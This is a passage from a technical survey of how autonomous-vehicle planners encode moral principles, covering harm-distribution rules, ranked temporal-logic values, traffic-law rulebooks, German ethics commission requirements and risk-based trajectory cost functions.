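- The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm.
- The egalitarian rule multiplies expected harm by its variance, a measure of how unequally it falls, and minimises the result.

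In the simulation, two pedestrians suddenly walked into the road. The car moved into the opposite lane to avoid them and found another vehicle directly in front of it. It could hit that vehicle, a pedestrian or the barrier beside the pavement. Under all three rules it hit a pedestrian, but at different speeds:

| Rule | First action, while steering hard | Predicted harm: own car, other vehicle, pedestrian 1, pedestrian 2 | Speed at impact |
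|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian | keep the same speed | 0.38, 0.73, 4.38, 4.00 | 4 m/s |
| Utilitarian | brake | 0.36, 0.69, 3.90, 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | accelerate | 0.43, 0.82, 4.91, 4.60 | 4.5 m/s |

The utilitarian car's action was better for everyone than either of the other two, which is odd, since the Rawlsian and egalitarian rules are supposed to help whoever is worst off. The software's predictions partly explain this. In the Rawlsian run, it predicted that braking while steering hard would lead to a crash with the other vehicle, with a harm of 6.94. In the utilitarian run, it predicted a harm of only 0.69 for the same action. The predictions probably differ because they include later steps, which the rule also controls. With the figures from the utilitarian run, the car would have braked under all three rules. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the moral theories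 differ.

The egalitarian rule is also flawed, because it can favor a greater harm that is shared equally. If the car in the failed-brakes case had a fourth option that killed all four people, the harm would be perfectly equal, so the variance and the result would both be 0. The rule would choose that option over killing one person. In the simulation, it picked an action predicted to hit both pedestrians. Chauvier, Dogan and their colleagues noticed that this rule did more harm than the others and suggested replacing the variance with another measure.

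In their simulations of ordinary driving, the software looked only two seconds ahead, so the car sometimes began to pull round a pedestrian before the software had established whether the car could finish the manoeuvre. In one run, the car got into a situation with no safe action and hit the wall. Looking one step further ahead prevented this crash but raised the computing time from about 60 seconds to 802. Some dilemmas arise because the planner doesn't look far enough ahead, and a better moral rule for dilemmas would not remove them.

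### Claims of different strength

All three rules treat a unit of harm as equally bad whoever suffers it. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes the same five researchers' Ethical Valence Theory, which drops that assumption. In this theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, which is stronger the more badly that person would be hurt. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to protect this person ahead of others. A moral profile then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

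In one example ranking, young pedestrians have the highest valence, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. A profile called risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence as long as the danger to the car's passengers isn't severe. Another, threshold egoism, protects the passengers as long as the danger to anyone with a higher valence isn't severe. The danger counts as severe when the change in velocity exceeds a limit taken from accident research, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s in a frontal collision between vehicles.

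Both profiles were tested on a dilemma in which a car carrying a child and two adults had to hit a child on foot, an oncoming car or a wall.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | hits the child | hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | hits the wall | hits the child |

At 7.5 m/s, hitting the wall isn't severe for the passengers, so the altruistic car accepts it to spare the child. At 15 m/s the impact is severe for them, so the altruistic car protects its passengers and runs the child over. The egoistic car does the opposite at each speed, because the danger to the child is severe only at 15 m/s. A buyer who chose "altruism" from a menu would probably not expect the car to reverse its choice at the higher speed.

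In the original failed-brakes case, every danger is severe. If everyone is an adult, the altruistic car steers to the verge rather than sacrificing its passenger, because the ranking puts two pedestrians above one. The egoistic car steers into the barrier. If the person on the verge is a child, the altruistic car goes straight on and kills both adults, because the ranking puts one child above any number of adults.

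Evans and colleagues present these settings as examples and leave the right ranking to regulators and studies of public opinion. They also report the engineer Noah Goodall's warning that if cars hit motorcyclists with helmets because they are more likely to survive than those without, motorcyclists have a reason to stop wearing helmets. Valences based on age have a more immediate problem, since Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions based on personal features.

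Evans, de Moura and colleagues present a later version in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023). They now deny that machines make ethical decisions at all, because a program doesn't understand what its numbers refer to. They compare the car to a coffee machine that serves whomever its program selects. If the machine serves young men and never old women, it has no opinion about either group, but people can still object to the result and demand a different program.

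The formulas changed too. In the 2020 version, valences mattered only in a dilemma. In the 2023 version, they also multiply the cost of coming close to someone in ordinary driving:

cost of consequences = cost of traffic violations + Σ (valence weight of person i × cost of being near person i)

The car therefore slows down earlier, or leaves more room, for a person with a stronger claim. This is a more plausible use of valences than choosing a victim, because it affects every journey and can prevent some dilemmas.

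For dilemmas, the later version also adds two restrictions to the Rawlsian rule. The car must still obey the traffic code, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. Evans and colleagues give the example of a complete ban on driving onto the pavement. In the failed-brakes case, such a ban would protect the person on the verge, whom the car would sacrifice under all the harm-based rules of 2020.

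### Several moral theories at once

An engineer who can't decide between moral theories might prefer a planner that takes several into account. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Simon Kolker, Louise Dennis and two colleagues, describes one that uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Before acting, you imagine yourself after each possible outcome and ask whether you would have reason to regret the decision, given what you could have known when you made it.

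For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret giving up the chance to save people. If it researches the drug and fails, it won't have that regret, because it took a reasonable risk.

The planner turns these regrets into attacks between arguments. Each possible outcome of a policy provides an argument for that policy. An outcome of policy A attacks an outcome of policy B, according to a given moral theory, if both of these hold:

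- B's outcome is worse by that theory than A's outcome;
- B was expected to be worse by that theory than A.

To calculate a policy's non-acceptability, the planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on that outcome, then adds the results. It chooses the policy with the lowest total. The user can also rank the theories, so that a lower-ranked theory can't be used to attack a policy that a higher-ranked theory places above the attacking policy.

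In the uncertain version of the failed-brakes case, for example, each option has two possible outcomes, one with deaths and one without. One moral theory counts deaths, and another forbids steering at a bystander.

| Option | Attacked outcomes | Number of attacks on each | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | both people die (0.9) | 4, for the deaths | 3.6 |
| Steer to the verge | both outcomes (total 1.0) | 4, for steering at a bystander | 4.0 |
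| Steer into the barrier | the passenger dies (0.8) | 1, for the death | 0.8 |

The planner steers into the barrier. This option has the second-lowest number of expected deaths, but it breaks no rule about bystanders. If the user ranks the number of deaths first, the planner steers to the verge instead. Either ranking produces a choice, whereas a hard constraint would have ruled out all three options.

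The retrospective procedure makes a difference only when theories conflict. It adds nothing when utilitarianism is the only theory. In that case, the policy with the highest expected utility can't be attacked, because no other policy was expected to do better, and every policy with a lower expected utility is attacked at least once.

The planner uses a version of AO*, a search method for problems in which an action can have several results, to find the policies worth comparing. It works from the start state and discards any partial policy if another is at least as good on every moral consideration and better on at least one. It then lists the possible histories of the remaining policies and works out the attacks. The planner can also handle ordinary goals and costs. Users set a budget so that an agent can't keep doing good without ever reaching its goal, like a business that gives to charity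 until it is bankrupt.

The main test is an old case from ethics. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die before more arrives. His neighbour Carla has some, but taking it without permission would be theft and might leave her without enough. In the experiment, new insulin arrives after 200 minutes, and Hal's available actions are waiting, going to Carla's house, searching it, leaving money and taking the insulin.

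| Theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal | steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | steals | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | waits | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | steals | 0.237 |

The researchers say that stealing matches intuition when the two people count equally, since Hal is in greater danger. But the margin is small, with stealing raising Hal's expected score by about 1.3 and lowering Carla's by about 1.1. When they replaced the ban on theft with a rule that allows it with compensation, and ranked Carla's welfare below that rule, Hal left as much money as he could and non-acceptability fell to 0.147.

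Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially, so the researchers recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### What these methods can say about how harm comes about

A reward in an MDP depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. A state that records a person's death doesn't show whether the car steered at her or failed to avoid her, unless the modeller has stored that information. Distinguishing causing harm from allowing it therefore requires extra variables or labels. Forbidden states and penalties for neglected duties can include a fact such as "killed by a swerve", but the modeller has to define when it becomes true. The virtue framework can mark one action as approved and not another in the same state, but it doesn't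 represent the reason.

The harm-based rules of Chauvier and Dogan and the valences of Evans and colleagues compare injuries regardless of what led to them, so they don't distinguish causing harm from allowing it. The later ban on endangering uninvolved people is closer to ordinary moral thinking because it protects the bystander by the roadside, but it depends on who was involved, not on what the car did.

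The Golden Rule principle can express part of the distinction without a label. It compares a person's expected value before an action with their expected value afterwards. If the model already assumes that the car will roll on, the two people on the crossing start with a low expected value, and going straight on doesn't lower it. Steering to the verge lowers the expected value of the person there. With a small tolerance, the principle would therefore allow only going straight on, as the do-no-harm test does, and what it allows would depend on the default in the same way.

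The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* is the most flexible of these systems in practice. Its moral theories can evaluate each step using the state, the action and the result together, so one theory can classify steering at someone as wrong while another counts deaths. But it was tested only with simple theories about welfare and stealing, and a modeller would have to write the theory that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it.

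None of these systems tests whether a harm is used as a means, for example by deleting a death from the model and running the policy again. The general form of Svegliato and colleagues' system would allow such a test, because ρ can be any function that accepts or rejects a policy, but none of their three principles includes one. Under uncertainty, the test's result would also be a matter of degree. If the heavy man's body on the slip road stops the car 80% of the time, and the car would have stopped without him 30% of the time, his death raises the chance of saving the two people by 50 percentage points. Someone would have to decide how large that increase must be before his death counts as a means.

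## Ranking values, traffic rules and legal limits

If a planner adds up moral values or rewards, enough small gains can outweigh one large loss. Many people would reject this for a car, which may not run someone over to save any amount of time. An engineer can prevent such trade-offs by ranking values instead of weighing them. In a lexicographic order, a lower-ranked value counts only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Traffic codes contain rankings like this, and so do the German rules on what a car may do when it can't avoid hurting someone.

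### Values that cover a whole journey

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, write values in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about a sequence of states. Its operators for time are:

| Operator | True if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds one step later | the car is slower in the next step |
| G p ("always") | p holds at every step from now to the end | the car never hits anyone |
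| F p ("eventually") | p holds at some step | the car gets past the cyclist |
| p U q ("until") | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | the car keeps to its lane until it reaches a passing zone |

A value that begins with "always" covers harm that occurs during a plan, even if it is later undone, such as a cyclist's injury that heals. In Lindner and colleagues' approach, the modeller has to add an extra fact to capture such harm. LTL can also refer to actions, as in "the car never performs the action of crossing the line", so the same list of values can contain rules about both what the agent does and what results.

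The "until" value in the table is false on a road with no passing zone, even if the car keeps to its lane throughout, because "until" requires the second condition to come true at some point. The engineer should instead require that the car be in a passing zone whenever it is over the line.

### Comparing plans by ranked values

Grandi and colleagues rank values in levels, with the most important at the top. Their example is a childcare robot that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. At the top level, each child must have at least one toy at the end. Below that, nobody may ever take a toy from someone else, and at the lowest level both children must end up with the same number. If there is only one toy, no plan satisfies all three values, so the robot gives it to one of the children. If equality and the top-level values swap places, the robot keeps the toy, because the children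 are then equal, with none each.

The car stuck behind a slow cyclist, from the interviews with experts, gives a driving version with three ranked values:

1. Safety: the car never collides with anyone.
2. Law: the car never crosses the solid double line.
3. Progress: the car eventually gets past the cyclist.

Suppose the opposite lane is empty and the cyclist keeps riding. Staying behind satisfies safety and law, while overtaking satisfies safety and progress. Since the plans tie on safety and the law ranks above progress, the car stays behind. If progress ranked above the law, the car would overtake. The engineer only has to rank the values, not decide how many minutes of delay would justify crossing the line.

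When a level contains several values, plans can be compared in two ways. The quantitative comparison counts how many values each plan satisfies at that level. Under the qualitative comparison, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, the two are qualitatively incomparable, regardless of which values they satisfy at lower levels.

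The quantitative and qualitative comparisons give different results in the failed-brakes case. Suppose the top level contains one value for each of the four people, "this person is always alive", which requires separate variables for the two people on the crossing. Going straight on satisfies two of these values and each swerve satisfies three, so the quantitative comparison ranks both swerves first and uses the next level to break the tie. If that level contains the rule "never drive onto the verge", the car steers into the barrier, and the passenger dies because of a minor traffic rule. Under the qualitative comparison, all three options are incomparable. Each swerve saves the two people on the crossing but kills somebody who would have lived if the car had gone straight on.

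Using a single value, "nobody ever dies", would be worse. All three options violate it once, so they tie on the highest-ranked value, and the car could kill two people instead of one because of a lower-ranked value such as punctuality. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, published by Louise Dennis and colleagues in 2016, presents a framework for unmanned aircraft that can avoid this problem. As Grandi and colleagues describe it, the framework ranks values in a way equivalent to their quantitative comparison, but it can also record repeated violations of the same value. Two deaths could then count as two violations. However, the framework requires each violation to be attributable to a single action or omission, so it can't express a condition on a whole journey.

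Grandi and colleagues considered numerical weights and rejected them, because they wanted a guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never together override safety. This guarantee causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. A car that puts minimizing its probability of a collision above everything else will probably stay parked, as would a car banned from taking any chance of reaching a forbidden state. Their framework avoids this problem only because every action in it has one known result. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) ranks policies for uncertain outcomes, first by least harm and then by most good.

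### When other people's choices are unknown

The car chooses only its own plan, but the outcome also depends on what other road users do. An optimistic agent compares its plans by their best possible outcomes, and a pessimistic agent compares them by their worst.

Suppose the car and the cyclist are approaching a bend. The cyclist may keep riding or pull over, and an oncoming driver may come round the bend or turn off before reaching it. The three values have the same ranking as before.

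| Plan | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | the cyclist pulls in: safety, law and progress | the cyclist rides on: safety and law |
| Overtake | the driver turns off: safety and progress | the driver comes round the bend: none |

Staying behind is better on both comparisons. But if the line is broken instead of solid, overtaking is legal, and both plans can satisfy all three values when everyone else behaves helpfully. The optimistic car then has no reason to wait rather than overtake on a blind bend. The pessimistic car still stays behind. But it also has no reason to wait if the model includes the possibility that the oncoming driver swerves into the car, whichever lane it is in, because both plans can then end in a collision before the car passes the cyclist.

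Grandi and colleagues prove that this can happen generally. Optimism can't distinguish plans if the best outcome remains possible whatever any one agent does, and pessimism can't if the worst outcome does. They therefore add two kinds of anticipated blame, which they define for one value at a time:

- An agent is *actively* blameworthy if its plan guarantees that the value is violated, whatever the others do, although some combination of plans would have satisfied it.
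- An agent is *passively* blameworthy if the others might act in such a way that its plan violates the value, when a different plan of its own would have satisfied it.

On the road with the broken line, overtaking is passively blameworthy for a collision. If the driver comes round the bend in her own lane, the car hits her, but it would have missed her if it had stayed behind. Staying behind is blameworthy only for failing to make progress, and not for a collision, because a driver who swerves into the car would hit it under either plan. If the line is solid, overtaking is also actively blameworthy for breaking the law, since nothing anyone else does can make it legal.

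This gives the answer most drivers would expect. However, Grandi and colleagues don't say how to turn blame for separate values into a ranking of plans. An engineer could have the planner first avoid blame for the top value, then for the next, which would keep the car behind the cyclist.

Passive blame also takes into account anything the model allows other people to do, however unlikely. For example, the model might include a driver who veers into the near lane, hitting a car that stays behind but missing one that overtakes. Staying behind would then also be passively blameworthy for a collision, so blame would no longer distinguish the plans on safety. The definition needs to account for what road users can reasonably expect of one another.

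These comparisons can also take a lot of computation:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Compare two plans when everyone's actions are known | polynomial time |
| Check that no better plan exists when everyone's actions are known | PSPACE-complete |
| Compare two of the car's plans optimistically or pessimistically | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether the car would be blameworthy for violating a value | PSPACE-complete |

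The last two are hard because the program may have to search through everything the other road users could do. If two other road users each have three options in each of three steps, there are 729 combinations for each of the car's plans. With five, there are more than 14 million. Using coarse manoeuvres keeps the number of steps small but doesn't reduce the number of road users at a crowded junction. The framework also assumes that everyone has perfect information and shares the same ranked values, but the driver behind the car probably ranks them differently and may care more about progress.

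### Traffic rules and the duty of care

Traffic law already partly establishes what road users can expect of each other and which rules give way. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for the traffic codes of American states, forbids a car to stop in an intersection except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic. Henry Prakken, who studied how to make self-driving cars comply with Dutch traffic law, found that conflicts between rules need explicit priorities. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues formalised such priorities in what they call rulebooks. In a rulebook, each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates it, and an ordering determines which rules take priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. These scores let a rulebook distinguish a car that crosses a line by ten centimetres from one that crosses it by two metres, which the value "never cross the line" can't do.

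Someone still has to rank the rules in a rulebook. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) takes its ranking from American law. Co-author Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the project began with a policy at Ford of always following the law. The researchers wanted to know whether this policy applied to automated cars, and when such a car might break a traffic rule.

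They regard driving as a social contract in which everyone owes everyone else a duty of care. They reduce it to principles in this order:

- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- The car may set aside a traffic rule if it must do so to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, has no lawful way to avoid it, and predicts greater harm from following the rule.
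- Otherwise the car follows every explicit traffic rule. Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

These principles distinguish three situations involving a cyclist and a solid double line:

| Situation | What the car does |
|---|---|
| The cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, and the opposite lane is empty | crosses the line to avoid the cyclist, then returns |
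| The cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, and a car is coming the other way | stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can |
| The cyclist is merely slow, and the opposite lane is empty | stays behind |

The legal basis for crossing the line is the defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must not have caused it intentionally, there must be no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a Californian judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held in 2016 that leaving a lane to some degree isn't an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

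In the third situation, no collision is imminent, so the explicit rule applies. Several experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues thought that a car in this position should overtake. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience may make a car slower than a human driver, but they want developers to ask the regulator to change a bad rule rather than choose for themselves which laws to follow. The wording of the rule may also leave room for judgement. D'Amato and colleagues think that if a code allows drivers to cross the line to avoid an obstruction, a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one. It is harder to say whether a slow cyclist is an obstruction.

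To apply the principles, a planner needs a test for when the car breaks its duty of care. D'Amato and colleagues draw an envelope around the car, a minimum distance that depends on its speed, the road surface and the kind of road user nearby. A smaller envelope, roughly zero plus an allowance for sensor error, defines a collision. The planner predicts, up to about ten seconds ahead, whether anyone will enter either envelope. It assumes that others behave reasonably, an assumption missing from the definition of passive blame. A person the planner predicts the car will hit is an "imminent hazard". The car may come too close to the imminent hazard if it has no alternative, but it may not bring anyone else into its envelope to avoid the collision.

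The principles don't account for how bad a collision would be. If the car could avoid killing the cyclist by scraping the side of an oncoming vehicle, it would have to stay in its lane. Gerdes argues that nobody can predict the effects of a crash reliably enough to compare them. This is fair for many crashes but less convincing when the choice is between a scrape and hitting a cyclist at speed. D'Amato and colleagues also cite Thomson to support putting individual rights above the general good. But in the paper they cite, she allowed the bystander to turn the trolley onto one person, so their principle is stricter than her account.

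In the failed-brakes case, the duty of care rules out steering onto the verge, because the person there is not in the car's path until the car steers at them. The principles are less clear about steering into the barrier, which isn't a road user. But they require an evasive manoeuvre to end in a safe state, and Gerdes finds it unpalatable that a car might sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people. The car would therefore most likely go straight on, as it would under the do-no-harm test.

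Gerdes's main argument for containing a crash does not fit this result. He says the car should resolve the conflict with whoever created it, such as a cyclist who cut in front, and not involve anyone else. The two people on the crossing did not create the danger, which comes from the car's own brakes, but the principles still leave them exposed to it.

### German rules for unavoidable harm

Germany has written rules on this kind of situation. Its transport minister appointed an ethics commission in July 2016, which presented 20 rules in June 2017, as Christoph Luetge (2017), in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, recounts from his time as a member. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), requires engineers to prevent dilemmas wherever they can. If a car can't avoid causing harm, four of its requirements matter to a planner:

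- The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility may not sacrifice people who are not involved.

German law contains some of these requirements but not all. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, or *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), sets conditions for driverless cars. In the version of November 2023, such a car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not give either life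 more weight because of personal characteristics. The section doesn't ban offsetting or protect uninvolved people. Parliament has since changed the Act, most recently on 12 May 2026, according to a later edition from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz. Engineers should therefore check the current wording.

The Act also covers the everyday case in which a car can continue only by breaking traffic law. The car must stop in as safe a place as possible, turn on its hazard lights and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. For example, if a double-parked van blocked the lane, the car would have to stop and ask before crossing a solid line. It wouldn't need to ask when behind a slow cyclist, because it could legally continue at the cyclist's speed. If a cyclist swerved in front of it, the car would have no time to consult the supervisor.

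### What the law requires of a planner

Each requirement changes a different part of the planning task:

| Requirement | In the Commission's rules | In section 1e | Change to the planning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life has the highest priority | yes | yes | rank the values for people above all others |
| No weighing by personal features | yes | yes | give every person the same value |
| No offsetting of victims | yes | no | do not add up values across people |
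| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | yes | no | add a fact for each person: "involved in creating the risk" |

The priority of life is a lexicographic order, so no amount of property damage can outweigh a life. A planner that adds up values would need to assign each life a very large number to guarantee this. The Ethics Commission points out that ranking only the immediate harm can go wrong, because property damage such as an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a whole city could lead to injuries. The Commission kept the rule anyway because it is technically feasible and should reduce harm in most cases. A planner that could predict such consequences would count them as harm to people.

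The failed-brakes encoding already gives people equal values. It is unclear whether the rule would forbid counting the passenger double, since being a passenger is a role and not a personal feature like age. Personal features can also affect the decision indirectly. If the software estimates how badly each person would be hurt and takes into account that old people's bones break more easily, it will protect the old at the expense of the young, even if an injury counts the same whoever suffers it.

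The ban on offsetting affects more of the methods in earlier sections. It conflicts with the utilitarian test and with the condition on the final total in Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect, since both add up lives. The qualitative comparison avoids this conflict because it never prefers a plan for saving more people, but it does prefer a plan that saves somebody at nobody else's expense. In Patrick Lin's dilemma, it prefers either swerve to going straight on, which kills both the girl and the grandmother, but it doesn't choose between the two swerves.

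The Commission came close to this position but left one kind of case unresolved. It holds that a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. It adds that this may change if several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Suppose three people are in the car's path and it will kill all of them unless it swerves. If it swerves left it kills two, and if it swerves right it kills only the third. The qualitative comparison ranks neither option above the other, but counting lives favours swerving right. The Commission's members could not agree on cases of this kind and recommended further study.

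The Commission also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which looks like the offsetting it has just banned. It explains that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be in which position, and a rule that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand. If the failed-brakes case happened 100 times, cars that went straight on would kill 200 people on crossings, and cars that steered to the verge would kill 100 people standing there. If everybody were equally likely to be in each position, steering to the verge would halve everyone's risk. But somebody who waits for a bus on the verge every day and rarely crosses the road would be worse off. Whether the reduction is equal depends on how people use the streets,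 which the planning task doesn't describe.

The last requirement depends on whether each person is involved in creating the risk, which none of the earlier encodings records. This would be a true-or-false fact, set for each person at the start, that the car's actions couldn't change. A planner could then apply a means test or a do-no-harm test only to uninvolved people, or rank their protection first. The fact is easy to encode, but the Commission's rules don't define who is involved. The passenger seems to be, having chosen to travel by car, and the person on the verge seems not to be. The two people on the crossing are harder to classify because they are taking part in traffic, but on foot, and the danger comes from somebody else's car.

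In the failed-brakes case, the rules exclude steering onto the verge, since the person there is uninvolved. Steering into the barrier would kill the passenger to save two others, and the Commission refuses to impose a duty to die for other people, even when nothing else would save them. It discusses a similar choice on a hillside road, where a car must either go over a cliff or endanger children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to die, but if a programmer chooses, the driver loses the right to decide. The remaining option is to go straight on, which the rules allow if the two people on the crossing count as involved. If they don't, and letting the car roll on counts as sacrificing them, the rules forbid all three options, as the Asimovian test does.

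Section 1e alone is less restrictive. A car that treated all four people equally and steered to save the larger number might comply with it, because it requires harm reduction and doesn't ban choosing by number. The engineer would still need a way to choose between the passenger and the person on the verge without using personal features. The constitution may set a further limit. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a provision allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner, reasoning that sacrificing innocent people for others treats them as mere instruments. The Commission based its ban on offsetting on this judgment, though it also distinguished programming a car in advance from deciding to kill known victims.

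One of the Commission's rules states that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Commission regards every killing by an automated car as a wrong, but would not hold liable a manufacturer that had done everything reasonable to minimise the risk. It compares this with a death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly. The planner must still choose a direction when a dilemma occurs.

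### Letting a language model draft the rules

Somebody has to turn phrases such as "uninvolved" and "harm reduction" into facts and priorities that a planner can use. In the prototype Principles2Plan, a language model drafts rules from a principle the user chooses, and the user edits them. Its sample problems cover self-driving cars, care of the elderly and firefighting. The model also explains why the principle led to each rule and labels the features involved as good or bad, with dishonesty, for example, labelled bad. The user can therefore reject a rule because its reasoning is wrong, even if the rule itself looks sensible.

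Zhong and colleagues report that rules generated by the underlying method scored 0.82 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They call the results promising but not exceptional. Similarity is a weak test for legal limits, because "the car may sacrifice an uninvolved person" and "the car may not sacrifice an uninvolved person" differ by one word and could easily score as similar.

Because the prototype turns rules into action costs, its planner will break a rule if obeying it would lead to a higher total cost. This helps in a dilemma because the planner still returns a plan when every option breaks some rule. But costs preserve a strict ranking only if they are far enough apart. If the cost of a breach were 5 at the highest level of importance and 1 at the lowest, six breaches at the lowest level would outweigh one at the highest. If at most nine breaches were possible at each level,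 costs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would keep the levels in order.

No such spacing would express the ban on offsetting. As long as each person's death has the same cost, two deaths cost more than one, and the planner will sacrifice one person to save two. If a user approved the rule "never offset victims against each other" in the list but didn't notice in the code that the costs are added together, the planner would still break the rule.

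## How trajectory planners divide risk between road users

A ranking of rules can determine whether a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, but not whether it leaves her one metre of room or two, or passes at 30 km/h or 50. These choices also divide risk between her and the people in the car. The trajectory planner makes them, and it can estimate how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. Some engineers have expressed moral principles in terms of those estimates.

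### From many paths to one

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, present a planner of this kind from the Technical University of Munich. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
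3. It scores the trajectories in the best level that isn't empty.
4. It drives the one with the lowest cost for a single time step, then starts again.

In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) explains how the planner generates candidate trajectories. It starts from a reference path along the lane. It then varies the car's final speed and sideways position relative to that path, and joins each resulting end state to the car's current state with a smooth curve. Five sideways positions and five speeds would give 25 trajectories. In Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill*, Geisslinger says the software chooses among "thousands of possible behaviours" in a fraction of a second.

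Each trajectory covers the next two seconds, or about 28 metres at 50 km/h. Geisslinger tried longer periods, but they took more computing time without a significant improvement.

### Estimating collisions and harm

To estimate the chance of a collision, the planner predicts where other road users will be. A neural network takes up to two seconds of each road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road map. It returns a most likely position for every tenth of a second ahead, with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner then places the car's outline where the car is planned to be at that moment. The collision probability p is roughly the share of the other road user's distribution that falls inside the outline.

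Harm, H, runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change someone's velocity. For a collision between A and B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change for A is:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. A second formula converts this change into harm:

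H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records. One of them, c_area, depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists, who are injured more severely at the same Δv. H is the probability of at least a serious injury, so it doesn't distinguish deaths from non-fatal serious injuries. The researchers chose not to judge which injuries are worse. They also left out age, gender and property damage.

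Crash records can introduce an unintended bias. In the American data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner using these figures would have assigned less risk to hitting cars on the passenger's side, so the researchers treated the two sides the same.

The planner also has no information about how many people are inside another vehicle. Since it calculates one risk per road user, a full minibus counts as much as a single cyclist. In Nyholm and Smids's example of a truck veering towards a car with five people in it, the planner would count the five as one road user.

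The risk to a road user at any moment is p × H, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The planner takes the highest of these values along a trajectory as the whole trajectory's risk to that person. It can't simply add them, because the risks of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent.

### Five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues express four moral principles as terms of a cost function and a fifth as a limit. In the table, n is the number of road users and R is the risk to each.

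| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | the average risk |
| Equal treatment | J_E = average of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs | how unequal the risks are |
| Protecting the worst-off | J_M = (largest H)^γ | the greatest harm anyone could suffer |
| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ | the risk to people responsible for it, which counts for less |
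| Maximum acceptable risk | R ≤ R_max | a limit that the car may exceed only if it has no other option |

The cost of a trajectory's risks is then:

J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

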